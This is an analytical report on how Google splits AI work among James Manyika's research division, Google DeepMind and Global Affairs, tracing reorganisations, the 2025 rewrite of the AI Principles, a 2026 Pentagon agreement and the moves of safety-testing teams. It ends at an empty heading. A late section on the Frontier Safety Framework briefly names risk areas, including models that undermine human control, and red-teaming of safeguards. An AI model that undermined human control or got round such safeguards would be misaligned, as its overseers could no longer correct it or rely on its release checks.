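# How Google divides responsibility for AI between James Manyika's research division, Google DeepMind and Global Affairs

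## The three divisions and who runs them

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Three Google divisions share the work of building AI, keeping it safe and speaking about it to governments. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, which Google uses in its chatbot (the Gemini app) and for the AI answers in its search engine, and also sells to businesses and developers. Research, Labs, Technology & Society, led by James Manyika and called "Manyika's division" in this report, does research in computer science, quantum computing and applied science, tries out experimental products, and studies how technology affects society. Global Affairs, led by Kent Walker, handles public policy and lobbying and includes compliance functions.

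In practice the split is less tidy. Google has redrawn it several times since 2022, most recently in August and September 2026, so descriptions from the first half of 2026 name the wrong head of Google DeepMind. The table below shows the split in late 2026. Most of its job titles come from *Featured authors*, a list on Google's blog, as it stood in late August. In October, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) still described Manyika as a Google senior vice president.

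| Division | Main work | Head | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini models, frontier AI research, the Gemini app, tools for developers | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president (Demis Hassabis is chair, without daily duties) | Sundar Pichai |
| Research, Labs, Technology & Society | Google Research, Google Labs, learning and sustainability, technology and society | James Manyika, senior vice president | Sundar Pichai |
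| Global Affairs | Public policy, lobbying, compliance; the AI responsibility team since September 2026 | Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer | Public sources do not say |

Only Walker's row has a gap in the last column. He has handled legal matters for the company for two decades and global affairs for five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026), and he is also Alphabet's company secretary. Exa's *google Executives* has the fullest list of what he oversees: content policy, responsible AI, government and regulatory affairs, legal, risk and compliance. It is a compiled directory, so it is a weaker source than a company document.

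Alphabet's annual proxy statement to shareholders (2026) lists 14 directors and executive officers as of April, including Pichai and Walker but not Manyika, Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu. Walker therefore has a formal rank in the parent company that the heads of the two research divisions lack, and he very likely answers only to Pichai. In October 2025 the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy and reputational risks, the kind Walker manages, and to evaluate the company's positions on legislation. The committee met once that year.

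### How the lines moved between 2022 and 2024

Manyika's division began as a single new post. He joined Google in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting directly to Pichai (Fortune, 2022). He had spent nearly 30 years at the consulting firm McKinsey. Karombo (2022), in *Zimbabwean James Manyika to head up Google's tech dept*, described the appointment in the context of growing scrutiny of the ethics of large technology companies, and quoted Walker, already head of global affairs, welcoming him. Google told Engadget, for *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society*, that Manyika would explore that impact and shape the company's views on AI, the future of work and sustainability. The job dealt with ideas and outside relations, which made it closer to Walker's work than to an engineer's.

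Google's AI research was at that point split between two rival groups. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, had co-founded the Brain team in the United States in 2011, and it belonged to Google Research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and caught Google off guard.

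In April 2023, Pichai moved Brain out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind to form a new unit, with Hassabis as chief executive. He and Hassabis announced the change in *Google DeepMind*. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research and kept his existing technology and society teams. Google Research's remaining fields included the theory of algorithms, quantum computing, security, health, climate and, according to the announcement, responsible AI. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind.

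Google had hired Manyika to think about technology's effects, and he now ran a large research organisation that Dean had led. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that Dean would no longer oversee large teams, and that Manyika had already taken over some emerging technology projects earlier that year, when the executive Clay Bavor left. Those projects are probably why "Labs" was added to Manyika's title. Alba and Love also reported that Alphabet had announced in February 2023 that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for ventures with less immediate impact, and would treat its costs as corporate ones. This accounting change is relevant to DeepMind's later complaints about independence.

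After the merger, some teams in Google Research continued to build models. In April 2024, Pichai told employees in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, that every team focused on building models would move into Google DeepMind. He wrote that the move would make the large amount of computing power this work needs easier to manage and give Google's product groups a single point of access to the models. Google Research kept three areas: computing systems (including quantum computing), foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. It could still invent a new learning algorithm, but Google DeepMind would build any large models that used it.

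Under the same memo, Google Research also lost its computational photography and on-device intelligence teams to a new group for platforms and devices, and its responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. Yossi Matias remained the dedicated leader of Google Research, reporting to Manyika. Pichai now described Manyika's role as spanning Research, Technology & Society and Labs.

Pichai's only comment on relations between the two divisions was that Manyika and Hassabis "will keep working as closely as they always have". He did not say who would decide if they disagreed. The memo gave all model building to Hassabis, so the question hardly arises there. It is less clear who would decide on subjects such as AI in science or the effects of AI on society, where both divisions had staff and interests.

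### The change of August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages he and Pichai sent to staff that day. Hassabis remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and was its chief technology officer, took over daily control as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He also remained Google's chief AI architect. Pichai put him in charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

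Both messages use the verb "advise" for Hassabis's part in the models. He is to work with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, that Hassabis would explore the societal impacts of AGI and have few direct reports. Google gave Manyika a similar brief in 2022. The messages don't mention Manyika or Google Research, and they don't change his position.

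Dean left the same day after 27 years. He and three other senior AI figures, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, founded a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose as well as a profit motive) called Discovery Loop, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Google has invested in it and supplies its cloud computing. Dean, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer had led Gemini's development together. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June, so Gemini lost all three of its leaders in about two months. Dean had also been chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind since 2023, and Pichai announced no successor to that post. Hassabis's new title at Alphabet may come to serve the same purpose, though his stated duties do not include Google Research.

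Google said it made the change because AGI was near. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis give AGI his full attention, and Hassabis wrote that he wanted time and space for "the big picture". Pichai also gave a second reason, which was to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". Google was under pressure at the frontier, as its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its planned June release and was still unreleased. Google did not attribute the change to the delays, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that a spokesperson said the moves of Hassabis and Dean were unconnected. Cai noted that Alphabet gave no details about what prompted the moves or why they came together. A source told Cai that senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells the models, welcomed Kavukcuoglu and expected Gemini to become more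 product-focused.

Many staff at Google DeepMind saw it differently. Three of its engineers, speaking anonymously in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought that losing a chief executive without a replacement meant the parent company was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that there was a shift to Mountain View, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

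Three anonymous engineers are a small sample, but part of their account is on the public record. The head of the lab now has the same rank as Manyika and several other Google executives, and holds a second title at Google itself. The engineers' account also fits earlier changes. Alphabet folded DeepMind's costs into its own in 2023 and made DeepMind the sole builder of Google's models in 2024. A lab that every Google product depends on was always going to have trouble staying separate. Outsiders cannot check the promise of research autonomy because Google has not published any rule that would secure it.

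Pichai's list of what Kavukcuoglu oversees does not include safety work, though that could simply be because the memo was brief. Three weeks later, however, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind for Walker's organisation in early September.

### Where the remits overlap

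Manyika's published biographies reach into Google DeepMind's territory. ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a page from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has him advancing the most ambitious innovations of "Google, Google DeepMind and Alphabet" in AI, computing and science. XPRIZE's *Dr. James Manyika*, from a foundation that runs prize competitions, is similar, and adds that he reports to the chief executive. (Both give his title as president for Research, Labs, Technology & Society, where Google's blog has senior vice president. XPRIZE uses the two together, so they seem to describe the same job.)

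Both pages say that Manyika "focuses on" Google DeepMind's innovations, but they separately list the organisations he leads or oversees: Google Research, Google Labs, and the learning and sustainability teams, to which ITU adds Technology & Society. Google DeepMind is on neither list. The page *James Manyika* on Google's own blog does not mention Google DeepMind and describes him as leading efforts "across Google and Alphabet" to shape innovations responsibly. This most likely means that he can influence what Google DeepMind does but has no authority over it, although the first line of the ITU page, read alone, could easily suggest otherwise.

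Google Labs is harder to place because sources differ on who leads it. It makes experimental AI products, including NotebookLM, which can turn a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation, and Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. Manyika's title includes Labs, and the ITU page says he leads it. But Google's *Josh Woodward* describes Woodward, a vice president who also leads the Gemini app, as the head of Labs. He took over the app from Sissie Hsiao in April 2025 and kept Labs. *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Hassabis announced the change to staff in a memo. A month earlier, according to 9to5Google (2025), the product team for Project Astra had moved from DeepMind's research arm to the Gemini app division, so Woodward took over that work too.

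Woodward's position is fairly clear for the Gemini app. Pichai and Hassabis put the app under Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis's message lists "Josh" on Google DeepMind's executive team. They did not put Labs in Google DeepMind, and Manyika's title still includes it, so Woodward most probably reports to Kavukcuoglu for the app and to Manyika for Labs, though public sources do not confirm the reporting line for Labs. If an experiment started in Labs and became a feature of the Gemini app, it would pass from one division to the other while Woodward remained the vice president in charge of it, and it is not public which senior vice president would have to approve the release.

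A newer overlap dates from September 2026, when Google launched the DeepMind Institute. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described it as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers. Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*, reported that its three directors are Hassabis, Manyika and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who is also the institute's editor-in-chief. All three signed the opening essay on the website of the institute, which presents itself as the work of "the lab that pioneered the field", although Manyika does not run that lab. Manyika also co-wrote *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which the institute published eight days after the launch. It discusses the idea that AGI may arrive as a society of many agents and people instead of a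 single mind. Benjamin Bratton is a visiting researcher with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice president. The institute's first essays also included policy proposals, including one by Hassabis for a body to evaluate frontier models, a subject on which Walker's division speaks for Google.

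## The 2025 rewriting of the AI Principles and other joint statements

Hassabis and Manyika were signing joint statements well before the institute existed. The most consequential was Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post of 4 February 2025 in which they announced that Google had rewritten its AI Principles, its published rules for developing and using AI. The new version dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue, which had included weapons.

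### The 2018 list and its replacement

Pichai published the first AI Principles in June 2018 in response to staff protests over Google's development of AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking him to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in May.

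The text Google issued listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy. It did not ban military work, and Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the two texts on the subjects the old list covered and on human control.

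| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles |
| Other risks of harm | Go ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | The same test |
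| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The last two rows show that little of the 2025 text is new. Google had already promised human control in 2018, and it already weighed benefits against risks. But the 2018 list ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever their benefits, and in 2025 Google made them subject to the same weighing. International law also became a weaker constraint. It had limited what Google would build, and it is now one of several things that oversight should serve, in a sentence that names "user goals" first. If the user is an army, its goals may conflict with human rights, and the text does not settle which comes first.

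### The argument for the change

Most of the February post covers other subjects, including Google's annual Responsible AI Progress Report and an update to its protocols for severe risks from frontier models. Before presenting the new AI Principles, Hassabis and Manyika argue that AI has grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They add that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democratic countries have published frameworks that companies can now look to. They also describe a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believe democracies should win, and call on companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They never mention the list in the old principles, so they give no direct reason for removing it.

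The spread of AI is a fair reason to revise the weapons clause, which depended on a technology's main purpose. A general-purpose model doesn't really have one, since the same system can draft an email or sort intelligence reports. Google could have added a rule for general-purpose models sold to armed forces. But the clause governed what Google itself would build, and the wide availability of chatbots doesn't affect whether Google should build a weapon to order. The international frameworks could have replaced the list if they contained similar limits, but Hassabis and Manyika cite no provision on weapons or surveillance.

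Competition between states is more relevant. If authoritarian governments are arming themselves with AI, a company could reasonably decide to help democracies do the same. Neither signatory made that argument in the post, and Hassabis's later comments suggest a different one. In an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said Google could help defend against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. The 2018 text expressly allowed cybersecurity work for the military, so Axios overstated the old section when it described it as a ban on military use. Hassabis also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. That position would fit a narrower ban better than no ban. An appeal to freedom and human rights is, if anything, a reason to keep the surveillance clause. The published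 argument therefore supports amending the list rather than dropping it.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of a fixed commitment. The American privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), treated the change as a broken promise and cited reporting that the vague new language would allow work on weapons and surveillance. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, wrote to Pichai asking for a detailed description of how Google would uphold its promises of oversight and due diligence (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Google at first referred reporters to the post, according to Fortune (2025) and *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025).

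Hassabis told Axios that Google's values had not changed, that many companies now offered capable models, and that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the tradeoffs. In April, Perrigo (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* whether he had compromised, given that Google had agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to use its technology for military purposes. Hassabis said he had not. He said the world had become more dangerous and "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

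The test does date from 2018, but so did the exceptions to it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company that year, argues that a principle is something a company commits to in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. Turner credits the old list with working this way in 2018, when Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract.

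### Who signed and who explained

Pichai announced the principles in 2018 as chief executive. In 2025 he left the announcement to Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Manyika. By signing it together, the heads of both research divisions took public responsibility for the change, so neither division can present it as the other's policy. Their signatures don't show who proposed the change or who could have stopped it. Hassabis's name probably also served to reassure people, since he had obtained the 2014 promise and, by Turner's account, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

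Walker did not sign, but he defended the decision to employees. At a staff meeting that month, according to HR Grapevine (2025), he said that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that it was good for society for Google to have a role in discussions about geopolitics. Executives faced more than 190 questions from staff at the meeting. Google has not said who wrote the new text, who approved it or whether Global Affairs reviewed it. Walker probably had a say in removing a public commitment about weapons, but this is an inference from his job as chief legal officer.

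The February post begins by recalling a vision that Google published two years earlier, almost certainly *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*. That document appeared in January 2023, three months before the merger that created Google DeepMind. Its five signatories were Manyika, Dean, Hassabis, Pichai and Marian Croak, a vice president who led work on responsible AI. They included members of both rival research groups and the chief executive above them.

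The five committed Google to applying the AI Principles at every stage from research priorities to products, and to reporting regularly on progress. They also promised regular reviews of research and applications, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and help in shaping regulation. They said the 2018 principles put safety and the avoidance of harm "above business considerations", but also that Google would "continually interpret and update" the principles. They did not mention weapons. The 2023 statement never guaranteed that the list would stay, so the 2025 rewriting did not break any promise made in it.

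That December, Dean, Hassabis and Manyika (2023) quoted the January statement again in *2023*, a review of the year's research. Nobody from Global Affairs signed any of these three texts, although all of them deal with responsibility and two discuss regulation or national security. Google usually had its scientists and Manyika state its values in public. Walker's part in the 2025 change became visible only when staff demanded an explanation.

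### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In January 2026 Hassabis told Google DeepMind staff that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security work. Claw Times, relaying a Business Insider report based on a recording of the meeting, also quoted Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president of global affairs. Lue said a "robust process" checked such partnerships against the AI Principles, and the main question was whether benefits substantially exceeded risks. So the lab had its own policy executive, separate from Walker's division, to make the case for defence work to its researchers.

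By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a major Google competitor, refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. In late April the press reported that Google had agreed to let the military use Gemini on its classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

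Under the agreement, the technology is "not intended" for the two uses that worry critics most, and "should not be used" for them. One is mass surveillance inside the United States, and the other is autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards in the models if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on some kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that other parts of that contract might undermine it.

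The phrase "appropriate human oversight" also appears in the 2025 AI Principles, and in the contract it is only a statement of intent. The binding limit is United States law, which permits more surveillance than it may seem to. According to the legal experts Nolan cites, the authorities can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The 2018 list would have given Google grounds to object, because it referred to international norms and not only to what one country permits. Whether the old weapons clause would have blocked the deal is less clear, since Gemini isn't mainly a weapon.

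A harder problem is that Google's remaining test may be unworkable here. Turner argues that the company cannot weigh benefits against harms without knowing what the military is doing with the model, and it is unlikely to find out when the work is on classified networks. Hassabis's 2025 distinction between widely available technology and custom work doesn't help much either. He had said that Google's custom defence work would concentrate on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity. Gemini is a general model, but a version whose safeguards Google must change at a government's request is not quite the product others can buy.

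Google has not said which executive or division signed the agreement. Google Cloud sells the models, so it most likely handled the contract. Turner's essay says that Pichai signed it, but the passage is about who deserves blame, so it is not good evidence that he personally did. Google defended its position in a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, and that many colleagues had never heard of it.

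Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter to Pichai opposing a deal before it became public, and the same researcher put the total at around a thousand by early May. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes the letter's central demand, that Google "reject any classified workloads". About 4,000 had signed the petition over Project Maven, and Google gave up that contract. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that layoffs had since weakened employees and the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise.

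Turner tried to work through senior people instead. By Turner's account, about 250 staff of Google DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition in February asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March Dean signed, in a personal capacity, a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise on contracts. Google Cloud would have had two of its seven seats, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any case where it overrode the body's advice.

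On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who asked two senior members of Google DeepMind's policy staff to evaluate it. They passed Turner to their subordinates, who said an answer would take months, and Google signed the contract before they gave one. Senior managers had been assuring Turner that Google's leaders would not accept "all lawful use" terms. This is one side of the story, from someone who left in protest, though Nolan's reporting independently supports its description of the contract. If the account is accurate, the head of the lab could ask for a review of the terms but did not, or could not, make the company wait for it.

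Turner also reports that an ethics review did stop a project, leading Google to withdraw from bidding for a drone contract. A drone contract names the use in advance, so reviewers have something specific to assess, which they don't have with an agreement for any lawful purpose.

Several people resigned. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported in June that a Google director had left over the defence contracts. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she objected to the Pentagon agreement and to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She had earlier told Bloomberg that the company responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign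 In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report that several other workers had recently left the lab or were about to. Dean had left in August, but Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

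## Where the teams that test AI for harm have sat since 2022

The test that remains in the AI Principles is whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and it can be applied only if someone identifies the risks. Google has moved the teams that do this work four times since 2022.

| Date | Team | Size | From | To | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation (RESIN) | Unclear | Unclear | Compliance unit of Global Affairs | More centralised governance |
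| January 2024 | RESIN, split up | About 30 | Compliance unit | About 90% to Trust and Safety, also in Global Affairs | More investment in AI testing there |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Not public | Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where the models are built |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility team | About 90 | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

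### RESIN and the moves of 2024

RESIN checked Google's projects against the AI Principles. In its annual report on the principles, Google presented RESIN's 2022 move as a step towards "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that some of the team feared their work would focus more on protecting Google and less on preventing harm to consumers. Their fear was reasonable, because a compliance unit exists to keep a company within the law and its own rules, and a product can hurt people without breaking either.

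When Google split up RESIN in January 2024, most of its staff went to Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content on Google's services. They stayed in Walker's division but were no longer a single team responsible for applying the principles. Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and some employees already worried that it could start developing products dangerously fast. The article's sources said the split had made those employees more worried.

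Three months later, Pichai moved Google Research's responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. In the memo announcing the move, he wrote that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, where Google was "investing more in AI testing and evals" (evaluations). RESIN was almost certainly one of those teams. Pichai said the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer.

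Google now had two centres for this work, one in the lab that built the models and one in Global Affairs. Its yearly progress reports on responsible AI came to reflect this division. Laurie Richardson, vice president for Trust and Safety, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, introduced the February 2026 edition together in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

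### The move of September 2026

King leads the AI responsibility team, which tests Google's models for CBRN risk (the risk that a model helps someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm) and studies how chatbots affect users, including their psychological state. In late August 2026, King announced in an internal email that the team would move to Global Affairs. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the email and broke the story. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from Blueprint for Free Speech, reports that the Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board.

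Staff told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in Google DeepMind, and Google turned them down. DIGITIMES also mentioned a concern that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It told the Journal that many teams across the company work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety" for models and products.

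All of these accounts seem to go back to the Journal's report, and none gives the number of people who objected. Still, the worry about access is plausible because Google made the same argument in 2024 for putting responsible AI teams near the models. Two years later, it wanted to group a responsibility team with others doing similar work.

Testers who work beside the developers can hear about a new ability early and design a test for it before the model is finished. Working with Trust and Safety should help with the chatbot studies, because colleagues there know how people misuse finished products. I expect CBRN testing to gain less from the move, since it depends on early access to unreleased models.

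It is harder to judge whether the testers are more independent now. Inside Google DeepMind, King's team belonged to an organisation whose head had to ship Gemini, and by August a flagship model was already late. The testers could be freer outside the lab, for the same reason that companies often keep auditors apart from the people they audit. But Global Affairs argues Google's case to lawmakers and manages its legal exposure. If a test showed that a Gemini model could help someone make a pathogen, the result would strengthen the case for regulation and could end up in a lawsuit. Which conflict of interest is worse depends largely on whether unwelcome results can reach the people who approve releases without anyone in Global Affairs softening them, and Google has published no rule about that.

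Less is known about the safety groups that stayed behind. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous online summary, lists teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security among them, and says King's team will keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources. The summary is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the refused transfers, which show that some research groups were staying.

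Research on AGI safety very probably stayed too. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* describes an organisation within the lab called AI Safety and Alignment, which includes an AGI safety team and an older group, Scalable Alignment. Anca Dragan, who leads the organisation, also runs an AI safety lab at the University of California, Berkeley. No account of the September move mentions her organisation. If it did stay, people who used to work together in the lab are now in different divisions. In September 2025, King, Dragan and their colleague Four Flynn had jointly presented a new version of Google DeepMind's rules for severe risks (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

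The position of Tom Lue, the lab's own policy executive in January 2026, is also unclear. Blueprint for Free Speech describes King's transfer as part of a broader integration of the lab with the rest of Google, but does not say whether Lue's staff are included.

### Who can stop a release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the clearest public answer. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so it can block a new model. Products that use the model go through separate reviews, including central reviews by risk experts, so a new Gemini model could pass the lab's review and a product built on it could still fail a later one. The report does not name the forum's chair or members. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) said only that "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" assess test results, safeguards and risks before making a launch decision.

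Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which makes recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. The 2026 report describes no role for it in approving individual models. As chief executive, Pichai could presumably overrule the forum, though neither report discusses this.

Reviewers use the Frontier Safety Framework for the most severe risks. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. The lab has set "Critical Capability Levels" for these areas, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability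 Levels" in some areas for harm that would be significant but not severe.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches one of these levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework's single paragraph on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but it names no council or executive. The Launch Review forum may be that function, or it may act on another body's decision. Legal and compliance work is Walker's field, so Global Affairs probably had some part in these reviews before King's team arrived.

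The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement overall but called the governance section thin. It also objected that the framework relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The criticism is fair because an outsider cannot tell whether the right person approved a release if the rules don't specify who that is.

Published safety reports are the main way for outsiders to check Google's testing, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google may still have run the tests, but it did not make publishing the results a condition of release.

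### A CBRN test, step by step

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind must assess how close a new Gemini model is to the CBRN levels before releasing it. A model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

The testers work from specific attack scenarios. They try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, so that the results reflect what a capable user could get out of it. They then compare the results with an alert threshold, which should give warning before a model reaches the critical level. A model that reaches neither the tracked nor the critical level counts as an acceptable risk.

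If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses the danger more closely, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, which can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, acting against abusive accounts and verifying who users are. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and staff write an assessment of the remaining risk. For a model at the critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The framework recommends stronger security for such a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

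The governance function then decides. It can consider whether another company already offers a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing Gemini would add little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

Gemini 3 Pro went through an earlier version of this process in 2025. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and had outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, assess it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) presents the company's own findings and concludes that the model was safe to deploy. The table applies what is known about the organisation to a CBRN test before and after King's team moved.

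| Question | Before September 2026 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | AI responsibility team, in Google DeepMind | The same team, in Global Affairs |
| Who receives the result? | Executive reviewers; names not public | Not public |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | "The appropriate governance function"; members not public | Not public |
| Who approves the release? | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum; chair not public | Probably the same forum, but unconfirmed |
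| Who settles a dispute between testers and developers? | Not public; probably the head of Google DeepMind | Not public; probably Pichai |

If the forum is still in Google DeepMind, a CBRN result now has to pass from Walker's division to Kavukcuoglu's before a release. Previously the head of the lab ran both the testers and the developers and could settle disputes between them. Now Pichai is probably the first person with authority over both. The change could help the testers, because a senior executive outside the lab can take their side, but only if Walker is willing to delay a Gemini release over their findings.

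The move also affects what Google tells governments about risks from its models. Under the framework, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities where that would help. The people who would have found the problem now work in Global Affairs, which also handles Google's relations with governments.

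## Who speaks for Google on AI regulation

Google's official position on regulating AI in 2026 came from Global Affairs. Hassabis published his own plan three weeks later, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Manyika discussed the subject in interviews and a co-written essay. Hassabis's plan has the same basic design as the Global Affairs plan but would give a regulator more power over Google's models.

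### The white paper from Global Affairs

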